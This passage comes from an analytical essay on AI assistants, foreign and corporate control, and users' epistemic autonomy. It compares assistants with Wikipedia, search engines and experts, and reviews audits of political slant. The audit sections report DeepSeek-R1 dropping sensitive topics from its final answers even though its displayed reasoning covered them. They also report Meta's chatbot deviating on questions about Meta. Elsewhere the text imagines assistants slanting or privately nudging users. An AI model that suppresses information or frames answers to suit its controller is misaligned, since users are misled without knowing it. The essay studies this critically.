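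A bigger problem is that she may not know she has a reason to leave. The meat and supermarket examples both involve refusals, which customers notice. A slanted summary looks like any other summary, so the people it misleads are the least likely to switch.

Competition still helps, because a rival firm would profit from exposing a slant, and people who use several assistants may notice that the answers differ. But it helps only against influence that the competitors aren't all under. If Ana chooses among three assistants whose firms all answer to the same government, switching lets her avoid any one firm's influence but not the government's.

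### A controller that means well

Pettit and his allies don't think a firm answers the complaint by being decent and never abusing its position. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife Nora. Pettit points out that Torvald's complete goodwill would be enough if inferiority were the only problem. He thinks it is not enough, because Nora would still depend on that goodwill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theorists deny that self-restraint by the powerful even reduces domination. OpenAI's promise not to compromise the objectivity of its own products through system messages is self-restraint of this kind.

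This seems too strict, since a firm that keeps its promises is better for Ana than one that doesn't. But it explains why a published specification would be more valuable if outsiders could enforce it. Lovett has argued that rules reduce domination when they are public and reliably enforced, even if the powerful wrote them to suit themselves. If an independent judge could fine the firm for breaking its own specification, Ana would be better off even if its text stayed the same.

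*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) raises a separate worry about controllers with good intentions. Koralus starts from *nudges*, which change what people do without changing the options they have. For example, an employer nudges staff by enrolling them in a pension by default and letting them opt out. Cass Sunstein, the best-known defender of nudges, argues that some framing of choices is unavoidable, so it may as well help people, provided that officials are open about it and don't manipulate anyone.

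Koralus thinks AI undermines those safeguards. A warning label on a sugary drink looks the same to everyone, so people can argue about it in public, but an assistant can frame a choice differently for each user. Suppose the firm sincerely believes that voters worry too much about arbitration panels and has the assistant reassure them. Ana reads that her distrust of the panel is understandable but that few cases go badly. Her neighbour, the olive oil exporter, reads that arbitration protects small exporters. A journalist investigating the firm would have no single text to quote, and neither reader would know that the other had received a nudge.

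Koralus adds that communities learn by many people trying different things and comparing the results. If everyone makes decisions through systems with the same model of the world, fewer people run into the facts that the model gets wrong. So a benevolent firm that was mistaken about the panels might spread its mistake and make it harder to discover. Koralus doesn't want people to give up AI, because he thinks modern choices will overwhelm them without it. He proposes assistants that help users inquire by asking questions, as Socrates did. That would probably be an improvement, but somebody would still decide which questions the assistant tends to ask.

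### Three things "foreign" could mean

People who worry about foreign assistants may be worried about any of three things. The user may have no vote, court or regulator through which to challenge the controller. The controller's interests may be opposed to those of the user's country. Or the assistant may reflect values unfamiliar to her. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others, and they don't matter equally for epistemic autonomy.

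People with power over others are more likely to abuse it when their interests are opposed. The political theorist Ian Shapiro gives the example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only the black ones. The white children are just as vulnerable physically but have much less to fear. Similarly, on the treaty, Ana has more to fear from a firm whose government signed it than from a firm in a country with no stake in it. But her country's interests are not the same as hers. If she is a farmer whom the treaty would help, a foreign firm might want what she wants while her own government and its business allies want her to vote No. Domestic firms can also have interests opposed to their users'. People can cope with a source's interests when they know about them and can get advice elsewhere, as they can with a surgeon who earns a fee for operating.

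Of the things foreign control adds, unfamiliar values matter least in themselves. Suppose Ana asks the assistant about caring for her elderly father, and it treats moving him into a home as normal, though hardly anyone in her town would. She may be annoyed, but she will notice the assumption and can think about whether she agrees with it. People often come to examine their own values by meeting unfamiliar ones. The values she doesn't notice are the hardest to examine, and those may well be familiar ones.

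The lack of recourse matters most. Even if the firm were in a friendly country, shared Ana's values and had no stake in the treaty, she would have nobody to ask why its answers had changed, and no assurance that anyone could correct them. Toma (2025), in *Algorithmic Foreign Influence*, argues that influence from abroad can do harm without hostile intent. His example is TikTok in Kenya before the 2022 elections, where Mozilla Foundation researchers found more than 130 videos containing ethnic hate speech and inflammatory content, with over four million views in total, but no sign that a foreign power had ordered this. Toma would require developers to disclose and assess the effects of such systems, much as environmental law can hold a polluter liable without proof of intent.

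Pettit's "tough-luck" test helps show why recourse matters. You may be furious if the government builds a prison near your house, but if you share equally in an adequate system of control over the government, you can regard the decision as bad luck and not as a sign of ill will towards you. Ana could see a domestic media law that way, because she can vote against the government that passed it and her courts can review it. She has no comparable reason to see the result as just bad luck when a foreign firm decides how its assistant should discuss trade disputes.

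### When the domestic source is no better

A domestic firm may be as unaccountable as a foreign one. Hamilton mentions an American, Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. OpenAI ended the bid by blocking his access. The decision may have been sensible, but American voters had no more say in it than Portuguese voters would have had. If Maas is right that regulation is ineffective, Ana would gain little if the firm had its headquarters in her own capital.

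This objection is correct, so the complaint about recourse is not really about borders. It applies to a user in Ohio if nobody in the United States can make an American firm answer for what its assistant tells people. Users in different countries do differ in who could fix the problem. Pettit notes that people can address a complaint about domination to a bystander, such as the state, that could put things right, even if it did nothing wrong. Ohio's voters help elect a Congress with authority over the firm. The European Union has passed laws that bind American technology companies, and its market is too large for them to abandon lightly. Kenya could pass the same laws, but a firm might leave rather than comply. A user in Lisbon therefore has more recourse than one in Nairobi against the same American company, though it is foreign to both.

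Some people are better off with a foreign assistant. Suppose Timur lives in a country whose government jails journalists. Soldiers shot protesters in his city ten years ago, and the newspapers, schoolbooks and state-approved assistant all leave this out. An assistant from abroad tells him what happened, lists the evidence and translates eyewitness accounts. He has no influence over its controller, but the controller has no reason to protect his government. Using the assistant has not made his thinking less free.

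Timur cannot hold his own government to account either. If his country's elections are a sham and its courts obey the government, the state-approved assistant is foreign-controlled for him in the sense that matters, even though it is made in his own country. By using the foreign assistant as well, he prevents either controller from deciding alone what he believes. He gains less if he comes to rely on the foreign assistant for everything, and he may lose what he gained if the firm gives in to his government. Hamilton reports that X, the social media company, complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some posts before an important election.

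Governments like Timur's also find talk of foreign threats useful. In *The rise of AI sovereignty* (Asmolov, 2026), Gregory Asmolov finds that the Russian president's public statements present Western AI as a cultural threat, and AI in general as a means of power and of efficient government. He argues that such ideas influence AI policy debates well beyond Russia by encouraging other countries to treat AI as a matter of security and national control. He borrows the Soviet term *reflexive control*, which means shaping an adversary's perceptions so that it chooses what you want. He accepts that countries in the Global South have legitimate concerns, and wants people to be able to distinguish these from authoritarian influence.

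Companies also use the language of sovereignty. Grohmann (2026), in *Sovereignty*, describes how Amazon, Meta and Alphabet launched "digital sovereignty" programmes, under which a government may get data centres on its own soil that the foreign firm still owns. He prefers what Brazil's Homeless Workers Movement calls popular digital sovereignty, in which communities build and run technology themselves, with or without the state's help.

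These objections show that citizens do not necessarily become freer in their thinking when their own state takes control of the assistants they use. A minister who says that foreign AI threatens the nation's mind may be right about the foreign firm's power and still be proposing to take that power for himself. Whether Ana or Timur becomes freer depends on whether the new arrangement gives them any way to challenge whoever controls the assistant.

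### Values that nobody chose

Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that the way firms build models, whoever owns them, does deeper harm than deliberate slanting of an assistant. Because the training text comes mostly from the internet, the languages and assumptions of the global majority become a model's defaults. Training then compresses the text into billions of numbers that nobody can trace back to their sources. Later training changes the model's answers, but they think it leaves the underlying outlook in place. Minority ways of thinking remain in the model, but as departures from a norm that the minorities had no part in setting.

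Abiri and Towfigh use the example of a religious school. The school can choose its own library books, but if it adopts an AI-assisted curriculum, it also imports a model that tends by default towards secular Western reasoning. It can't easily build an alternative, because training a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and most minority languages don't have enough text. Abiri and Towfigh cite a 2025 benchmark on which even the best models scored more than 20 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. They argue that existing law doesn't help, because anti-discrimination law requires an identifiable decision or practice, and here the cause is the whole model. Even the EU's AI Act, which sets standards for the training data of high-risk systems, treats this as a matter of product safety. They want the law to govern how firms build models.

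This is not domination in Pettit's sense, since he thinks a dominator must know about its power, and a firm may not know that its model makes one kind of family or government seem normal. Other theorists hold that social structures can dominate people without anyone intending it. Either way, the problem affects epistemic autonomy. If Ana's assistant never suggests that her country might settle disputes through respected local mediators, as its villages used to, she may never consider it. An assistant that her own government trained on much the same text would probably leave out the mediators too.

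However, Abiri and Towfigh overstate how fixed the defaults are. They cite researchers who redesigned the later stage of training so that models represent a range of human values, and others who connected a general model to smaller ones that each represent a community. If such methods work, people can change the defaults a good deal without training a new model from scratch, and a community may not need hundreds of millions of dollars to do it. It would still need access to the model or a developer that will listen to it.

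### Whether imposed values coerce

If a model always carries some values, it matters who chooses them. Several writers on AI argue that everyone affected should choose them democratically, because otherwise the makers impose their own values on users. Steingrüber and Baum, who examine this argument, accept that reasonable people disagree deeply about values, so a firm cannot justify its choice by showing that it is correct. In their analysis, makers might impose values by claiming authority over users, which means giving them duties, or by coercing them, which means restricting what they can do. They think coercion is the more pressing worry, since an assistant that won't write a text in gender-sensitive language doesn't order the user to do anything.

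The argument for democracy then needs four claims: that the values built into an assistant can coerce its users, that this coercion is unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that leaving the choice to experts could not prevent unjustified coercion. Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four. Users who can easily switch are not coerced, so a supply of differently designed assistants might solve the problem without a vote. A democratic procedure needs rules, such as one person, one vote, and somebody has to justify those rules first. If everyone has to agree, the result may be too thin to guide an assistant.

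Experts could also use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. Suppose designers are 70% confident in a view on which adding a warning to an answer does 2 units of good, and 30% confident in another on which it does 10 units of harm. The expected value of adding it is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so they leave the warning out, although they think the view that favours it is more likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum recommend both expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopolies and against assistants that are too similar to one another.

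Most of what worries Ana probably isn't coercion. If the assistant refused to help her write a leaflet for the No campaign, she would notice and write it some other way. If it gave her a slanted summary, nobody would have forced her to believe it. A decision rule doesn't help her, because it gives the designers a reason for their choice without letting her find out what they chose or object to it.

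A democratic vote among all the assistant's users might not help Ana much more, since her compatriots could be 1% of the electorate and most of the other voters might live in the country that wants the treaty. She lacks a way to challenge decisions, which Pettit thinks people need alongside elections. A regulator with powers to inspect the firm would give her one, as would a court abroad that hears complaints from foreigners, or a supranational body of the kind Hamilton recommends. Even the fear of public disgrace might sometimes be enough, since Pettit allows that social pressure can keep the powerful in check. None of these would require Ana to run the firm, or the firm to share her nationality or values. Reliance on an assistant erodes a user's epistemic autonomy when its controller has power over what she believes and is not accountable for that power to anyone she can reach.

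## How an assistant differs from an encyclopedia, a search engine and a human expert

Ana relied on sources she didn't control long before she had an AI assistant. She learned history from an encyclopedia that strangers edited, she has used an American search engine since school, and she once paid a lawyer to explain a lease. If a foreign controller or a hidden interest were enough to erode her autonomy, these sources would have eroded it already. An assistant raises a new problem only if it differs from them in a way that affects her autonomy.

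The table compares an assistant with Wikipedia, with a search engine that returns a list of links, and with a human expert such as a lawyer.

| Feature | Wikipedia | Search engine | Human expert | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its sources | Yes, the rules require it | Yes, the results are sources | If asked | Often, but not for every claim |
| Same text for everyone | Yes, within one language | Nearly the same links | No | No |
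| Outsiders can see and contest changes | Yes | Yes for the pages, no for the ranking | Partly, through colleagues and regulators | Rarely |
| Independent parties behind the content | Many | Many, but one firm ranks them | One, whom others can check | Many wrote the training text, one firm shapes the answers |
| Adapts to the user | No | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Does the user's reasoning | Very little | No | Yes | Yes |
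| Liability for mistakes | Mostly the individual editor | Mostly the page's publisher | The expert, towards clients | Unsettled |
| Ease of switching | Easy, but no rival is as large | Easy, but one firm dominates | Slow and often costly | Easy |

An AI assistant most resembles a human expert, because both answer in private, adapt to the person asking and do some of the reasoning for them. Encyclopedias, search engines and human experts all come with safeguards, but these work less well than their defenders suggest.

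### Wikipedia's public record

Almost a million people a year edit Wikipedia, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Its rules require them to present significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, and to cite published sources. Editors of the English edition also keep a list that rates 880 often-discussed websites, from "generally reliable" down to "blacklisted". They don't enforce the list strictly, but it has some effect. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that only 0.6% of the Wikipedia articles it examined cited a blacklisted source.

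If Ana looks up the treaty there, she can open the article's history and see every change, with its date and the account that made it. She can also read and join the editors' argument over whether the arbitration panel belongs in the opening paragraph. She will probably never do any of this, but she benefits anyway because a trade lawyer or an angry opponent of the treaty might, and any correction they make will reach her too.

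Wikipedia's public edit history doesn't make it neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites research in which its articles tended to link right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-centre ones. An article in Quillette (2026) argues that an all-volunteer encyclopedia gives power to whoever has the most spare time, which favours activists, and that Democratic editors outnumber Republican ones by about three to one. These complaints are fair, and critics can support them because anyone can count the edits.

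One side can take control of a small Wikipedia edition even though every edit is public, because a public record helps only if enough people with the power to act read it. From about 2011 to 2020, a group of nationalist administrators ran the Croatian Wikipedia, blocked editors who disagreed with them, and played down the crimes of the country's fascist wartime regime. Croatia's education minister warned students in 2013 not to use the site, but the wider Wikipedia community took years to remove the group.

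States have also produced encyclopedias. After the Soviet leadership executed Lavrentiy Beria, its former secret police chief, in December 1953, subscribers to the Great Soviet Encyclopedia received new pages that included a long article on the Bering Sea, with a note advising them to cut out the article on Beria and paste in the replacement. This crude censorship required telling every subscriber which article to remove. The firm behind Ana's assistant could remove the arbitration panel from its answers without telling any of its users.

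### Ranked lists

A search for the treaty might bring up the ministry's page, a farmers' union, two newspapers and a law professor's blog. They disagree, and Ana can see who published each one. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that search engines, by showing people several sources, encouraged them to compare those sources and judge their credibility. They think conversational AI has turned the search engine into an "oracle", which gathers the evidence, weighs it and returns a single answer. The user keeps an illusion of understanding, because an explanation is always there, but can no longer check how the system chose the evidence.

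The weak point of a search engine is the order of its results, which one firm decides by a secret formula. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on this with 4,556 undecided voters. In the early ones, Americans used a mock search engine to read about two candidates in an Australian election, whom few of them knew. Everyone could open the same pages, but some participants saw the pages favouring one candidate first. The last experiment tested undecided voters during India's 2014 election.

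In Epstein and Robertson's experiments, biased search rankings raised support for the favoured candidate by 20% or more. This rise is proportional, so an increase from 50 supporters in 100 before searching to 60 afterwards counts as 20%. Many participants didn't notice the bias, especially when the researchers hid it by moving one page that favoured the rival near the top. Epstein and Robertson called the shift in support the *search engine manipulation effect* and warned that it could decide close elections.

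Later work supports the basic finding more than the warning. Epstein and colleagues have published a close replication and experiments on repeated exposure and on the suggestions that appear as people type. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that ranking influenced people's choice of news more than familiarity with the outlet did. But *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) notes that other researchers have questioned how strong the effect is. The Americans who read about the Australian candidates could rely only on the mock search engine, while voters in a real campaign also hear from relatives and television. The Indian participants were in the middle of a real campaign, but the researchers recruited only undecided voters.

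In an experiment reported in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), American adults gave their opinion before and after seeing up to ten search results in a heavily or minimally biased order. The bias helped predict changes in opinion only when people clicked through to an article. The experiment was small, with 200 evaluations for each of two collections of articles, but the result makes sense. A ranking influences people mainly by affecting what they read, so they still read the arguments in the words of a publisher they can identify.

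*Quantifying Search Bias* (2017) suggested either correcting for slant in the ranking or showing users how far their results lean. An assistant's answer would be harder to label this way because it has no list of separate items to measure.

### Licences, duties and second opinions

Ana's lawyer needs a licence to practise and can lose it. The lawyer is not allowed to work secretly for the landlord, and Ana can sue her for negligent advice. Ana can also pay a second lawyer who gains nothing by agreeing with the first.

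These safeguards can be slow. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. He did not disclose that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers were paying him. Other researchers looked for the link and didn't find it, and a journalist exposed the payments in 2004. The medical regulator did not strike Wakefield off until 2010, and many parents still believe him.

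Second opinions also fail when a whole profession is wrong. In the 1940s a patient's family could have asked several respected doctors about lobotomy and heard the same bad advice from each.

These rules mostly protect clients. The economist on the evening news needs no licence to talk about the treaty, and Ana can't sue her for a wrong forecast. Courts can hold companies to what their assistants tell customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that passenger had lost money, which is rarely true of a voter misled about an arbitration panel. So on political questions, liability does little to distinguish an assistant from most of the human experts Ana hears.

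Professional regulators also collect complaints. A client who thinks her lawyer is favouring landlords may be imagining it, but if nine clients report the same suspicion, the regulator can see a pattern that none of them could see alone.

### Foreign encyclopedias and broadcasters

From 1973 an American publisher sold the Great Soviet Encyclopedia in English. A reader in Ohio who consulted its article on capitalism was relying on a source controlled by a foreign state with an obvious interest in the subject. This doesn't seem to have eroded her autonomy, because she could tell from the title whose encyclopedia it was, her library had others, and any economist could quote an article and explain what was wrong with it.

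Foreign broadcasters are a harder case, because they don't always tell their listeners who controls them. The CIA secretly funded Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to communist countries, until the early 1970s. Its listeners could legitimately complain, since they couldn't take account of an interest they didn't know about. But the programmes themselves were public. Communist governments monitored them and disputed them publicly, and listeners could discuss a programme with a friend who had heard the same one.

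A court can also examine a public broadcast. When the European Union banned the Russian state channel RT in 2022 and its French arm sued, the judges could consider what it had aired. A regulator with the same suspicion about an assistant would first have to find out what the assistant had told people, and the firm would hold most of that evidence.

These cases suggest that foreign control and opposed interests aren't what makes assistants different. Radio Free Europe had a foreign controller, a political purpose and, for two decades, a secret funder. It still gave many listeners more control over their beliefs, because they could compare its broadcasts with the state's version of events.

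### AI summaries in search results

Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at or near the top of many results pages, with links to the sources. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they reach more than two billion people a month. Because the ordinary results remain underneath, the summaries are a good test of whether showing people the sources is enough.

*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes an experiment in which the economists Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen paid 1,065 American adults to install a browser extension for two weeks. Without telling the participants, the extension hid Google's AI summaries from one group, sent another group to Google's fully conversational AI Mode, and changed nothing for the rest. Google produced a summary for about 41% of searches. On those searches, the summaries cut clicks to outside websites from 0.62 to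 0.37 per search and raised the share of searches that ended without any such click from 54% to 73%.

The links inside the summaries accounted for about 7% of the remaining clicks, or roughly one click for every 39 searches. So even if a summary cites its sources carefully, hardly anyone will open them. Participants didn't find search any better with the summaries, and many of those sent to AI Mode dropped out or found a way back to ordinary results.

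Radsch, who campaigns for publishers, calls the results unambiguous, but they are better evidence of lost traffic than of lost judgment. The experiment recorded clicks, and a person who reads a good summary of a train timetable doesn't need to click. The experiment also counts against Gutoreva and colleagues' picture of how people used to search. Even with the summaries hidden, more than half of these searches ended without a visit to any outside website. Most people weren't comparing five publishers before AI, although all five were on the screen.

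Regulators outside the United States have begun to set rules for AI summaries. In June 2026 the British competition authority required Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI summaries, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes an interim order, issued on 8 October, that lets news sites leave the summaries without disappearing from search. Both cases show that a state can impose rules on a foreign firm that controls an AI system. But the rules protect publishers and may not help readers. If the best newspapers in Ana's country withdraw, the summary of the treaty will draw only on the sources that remain.

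### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, on 27 October 2025. Musk presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It had about 885,000 articles at launch and has more than six million now. A single firm's model writes the text, as with an assistant, but everybody reads the same text, as with an encyclopedia.

Outsiders could therefore study it almost immediately, and Triedman and Mantzarlis copied 99.8% of the articles within three days of the launch. More than half openly adapted Wikipedia, and 5.5% of all articles cited a source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, nine times the share on Wikipedia. That measure favours Wikipedia because its own editors wrote the list, but independent reliability ratings gave similar results.

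Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found 21 references per thousand words on Grokipedia and 35 on Wikipedia. Where the two differed most, Grokipedia's news sources leaned further right than Wikipedia's, mainly in articles on politics, history and religion.

Vlahos and colleagues had four AI models rate the neutrality of articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, against 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia was more favorable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia to social liberals. All four models rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though Grok rated the two almost equally. The exact percentages mean little because the models applied very different standards, with DeepSeek rating 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%.

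Readers who find faults in Grokipedia can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), an experienced Wikipedia editor who had made over 100 suggestions describes citing sources and trying to persuade the AI to change its mind. By February 2026, Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself, so it was mostly reviewing its own.

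*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) found no article that had changed since 24 April and about 13,000 suggestions waiting for an answer. The public log also listed many previously accepted edits as rejected, apparently because a mass rewrite in March had broken the links between the suggestions and the text. The firm had not announced any of this.

*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that updates resumed in late September. Adair, a journalism professor, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him and found that another article had merged his life with that of a dead baseball player. Wikipedia's much shorter article about him had no errors, but Adair thought it stressed the wrong events, and he credited Grokipedia with finding details that Wikipedia lacked.

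Grokipedia shows that AI authorship doesn't by itself make errors or slant hard to find. Researchers found both within weeks because the text was public, and DiResta and Robertson could detect the freeze because the log, though unreliable, was public. If Grok had given the same biographies only in private conversations, Adair would have known only about the mistakes in the answers he received.

Some of Grokipedia's content ends up in private conversations anyway. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. The same analysis found about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. Ana may be relying on Grokipedia a little without ever having visited it.

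### Which features matter

Several features in the table matter less than they seem to. Assistants often show their sources, but that doesn't help much if nobody opens them. Switching assistants is easier than changing doctors. Nearly everyone who talks about politics faces little liability for what they say. Like an assistant, a human expert adapts to Ana and reasons for her, and a good lawyer who does both can leave her better able to think about her lease.

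An assistant differs from these other sources because it gives private, tailored advice to a very large number of people under one controller. A corrupt lawyer also advises in private, but can mislead only a few dozen clients a year, and they can complain to a regulator. A broadcaster reaches millions, but its rivals hear every word. An assistant can reach as many people as a broadcaster without rivals hearing what it tells each of them. When Ana's assistant plays down the panel, only the firm that runs it can see that it has done the same for 200,000 of her compatriots.

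Testers can question the assistant and publish its answers, a safeguard that partly serves the same purpose as Wikipedia's public record. But those answers may differ from the ones it gave Ana after forty minutes of conversation, when it also had a saved note that she leans towards No.

The privacy matters more because the assistant also does some of the reasoning. If a search engine hides a page, Ana still judges the rest of the list herself. An assistant that has also weighed the arguments leaves her less to judge, so she has fewer chances to notice that something is missing.

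### Whether this is only a difference of degree

A sceptic can reply that these differences are a matter of degree. Search results already vary a little between users, newspapers have always weighed arguments for their readers, and village priests used to give private advice to everyone in the area. There is no clear point between the priest and the assistant at which dependence becomes a threat.

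A difference of degree can still decide whether a safeguard works at all. Suppose a sentence about the treaty is misleading, and each reader has a one in 1,000 chance of spotting and reporting the problem. If the sentence is in a public encyclopedia article with 10,000 readers, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. On average, about 1,000 people read it before somebody reports it, and an editor can then correct it for everyone who comes later.

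Suppose that an assistant gives the same misleading account in 10,000 private conversations. Its users are no more gullible than the encyclopedia's readers, so about ten will still spot it. But each of them corrects only her own belief, and the other 9,990 or so remain misled. The ten can complain to the firm, which may fix the fault for everyone if it was an accident. If the fault suits the firm, it would rather not act on their complaints.

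Some older sources also do poorly by this measure. On the same assumptions, a Wikipedia article with 50 readers has only about a 5% chance that someone will report an error, so an obscure page on a minor clause of the treaty may be little safer than an assistant's private answer. The Croatian edition of Wikipedia was worse because its administrators could undo corrections. A village priest probably threatened his parishioners' autonomy if he was the only educated person they ever spoke to.

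Ana's place on the scale also depends on how she uses the assistant. If she asks it where the treaty deals with appeals and then reads Article 14, she is using it much as she would use a search engine. If she sends her sister its summary, a second person can check it. She loses both protections when she asks for a verdict and accepts a convincing one without reading the treaty or showing anyone the answer. Relying on an assistant erodes a user's epistemic autonomy when its answers replace the sources she could compare them with and nobody else can see those answers and correct them.

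## Audits of what assistants from different countries say

Outsiders can't read Ana's conversations with her assistant, but anyone can ask it similar questions and publish the answers. Auditors do this systematically by writing a set of questions and sending each one to several assistants, usually more than once because an assistant seldom gives exactly the same answer twice. Then they sort the answers by fixed criteria, such as whether the assistant refused. People do the sorting in small audits, while in large ones another AI model does most of it and people check a sample.

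Audits mainly provide evidence about whether an assistant's errors favour its controller and whether a user could tell which questions to doubt. They also give Ana reasons to trust or distrust the assistant that don't come from the firm, and let other people see and dispute at least some of its answers.

### Finding a slant without a neutral answer

Auditors can mark an assistant's answer right or wrong if they ask when Portugal joined the European Union, but not if they ask whether a country should ratify a treaty. Giving both sides equal space isn't a neutral standard, since one side may have much better evidence. Auditors therefore compare assistants against some other standard, and their choice determines which kinds of slant they can find.

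| Auditors compare an answer with | They can find | They will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Other assistants' answers | A lean peculiar to one firm | A lean that all the assistants share |
| The same assistant's answer in another language | A lean that comes with the language | A lean equally strong in both |
| The same assistant's answer about another country | Special treatment for one government | Whether the two governments deserve different treatment |
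| The reasoning the assistant displays first | Points that drop out of the final answer | Points that never came up |
| Survey answers from real people | Whose outlook the assistant resembles | Whether that outlook is better than another |
| Checked facts | False statements | Misleading selections of true ones |

In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) turn the comparison with other assistants into a statistical test. They put the same questions to eight models. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar content get similar lists. A model's deviation on a question is the average distance between its embedding and those of the other seven models, and its overall score is its average deviation across questions. As a second measure, a judge model grades every answer for evasion and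 slanted framing. If one model gets a 6 out of 7 and the median grade of the other seven is 2, its deviation on that question is 4.

To check that the scores respond to slant, they trained a small model on a mixture of answers from Claude and from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for evading questions about China. The larger DeepSeek's share, the further the small model deviated. But the method can't detect a slant that all the models share. If seven assistants played down arbitration panels and the eighth discussed them at length, the eighth would get the highest score.

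### Chinese models on Chinese subjects

In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). China Digital Times, which archives censored material, had recorded at least one suppressed article on each topic. For comparison, the researchers chose 20 topics unconnected with China, such as global warming and the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

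R1 displays its reasoning before it answers, so Qiu and colleagues could compare the two. On 12 of the sensitive topics (1.9%), R1 returned an error message or a blank. On another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning covered the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with any of the neutral topics. The suppressed answers mostly concerned criticism of the leadership or calls for collective action, and they found none on technology or the environment.

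They also looked for subtler changes. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's real answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "objective", and more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are favourite words of the Communist Party's newspaper. This evidence is weaker, because two models will word an answer differently even if neither is censored. Unfortunately, users are also least likely to notice a change of wording. A blank reply is hard to miss, and they will probably notice an answer about something else.

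Refusal rates depend heavily on how auditors ask. In Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, DeepSeek refused about 36% of Chinese-language prompts on 145 sensitive items, compared with the 1.9% of topics on which R1 returned an error or a blank. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, refused 60% and 10%. No GPT or Llama model refused more than 2.8%.

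Some of the suppression comes from the way a firm runs its model. Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to two copies of R1, one run by DeepSeek and one by Amazon. Only DeepSeek's copy deviated clearly from the other models. So a user who hears that "DeepSeek censors" needs to know which company runs the copy she uses.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan, in Chinese and English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, scored the answers, with a second reviewer for doubtful cases. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid phrases such as "inalienable part" of China. This standard is clear but not neutral, because a model that reported both governments' claims without taking a side could fail it.

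DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 10 in both. Mistral Large 3, from France, scored 4 in Chinese and 3 in English, worse than one of the Chinese models. Ko counts 15 of the 17 models as biased by language, but the published scores differ between languages for only 12.

Ko also suggests that Chinese firms deliberately tune their English answers for foreign audiences, citing DeepSeek's chat model, which scored 5 in Chinese and 1 in English. The evidence is weak. Two other Chinese models scored one point lower in English, and another scored one point higher. Ko's test of the DeepSeek gap gives a p-value of 0.046, but it uses an approximation that is unreliable with so few questions. The exact test gives 0.125, so chance could easily explain the gap.

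Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, looked for slant in moral judgments by asking six models to rate the acceptability of acts such as paying an official informally or evading tax. On Mandarin questions involving institutions, DeepSeek was stricter than four Western models, with an effect size of 0.158. This means a randomly chosen DeepSeek rating would be stricter than a randomly chosen Western one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. In English the effect was less than a third as large, and on private dilemmas such as deceiving a friend there was no clear difference.

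Powdthavee attributes the gap to Chinese content moderation. But the analysis was exploratory, and DeepSeek was the only Chinese model in it, so the gap could be a quirk of one firm's training. Even if the explanation is right, few users would notice an effect this small.

### American and European models on their makers' politics

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also put 100 questions about sensitive American issues to their eight models. All eight, including both copies of R1, gave similar answers. This doesn't show that the American models had no slant, because most of the eight came from Western firms and would also have agreed if they shared a slant.

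They did find that a firm's interest affected an American product's answers. On 50 questions about Meta, the company's own chatbot deviated from the other models in nearly every category, while the downloadable version of the same model, Llama 4, did not. This matches the worry about controllers' interests more closely than most findings about states do, and the deviation affects American users as much as Ana.

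*Geopolitical alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a foreign policy the same and varied only who was said to support it: the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. This design needs no neutral answer for comparison. When asked only for a score, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the policy lower if China or Russia backed it. This resembles loyalty to their makers' side, though a careful human analyst might also treat Russia's support for a policy as information about it.

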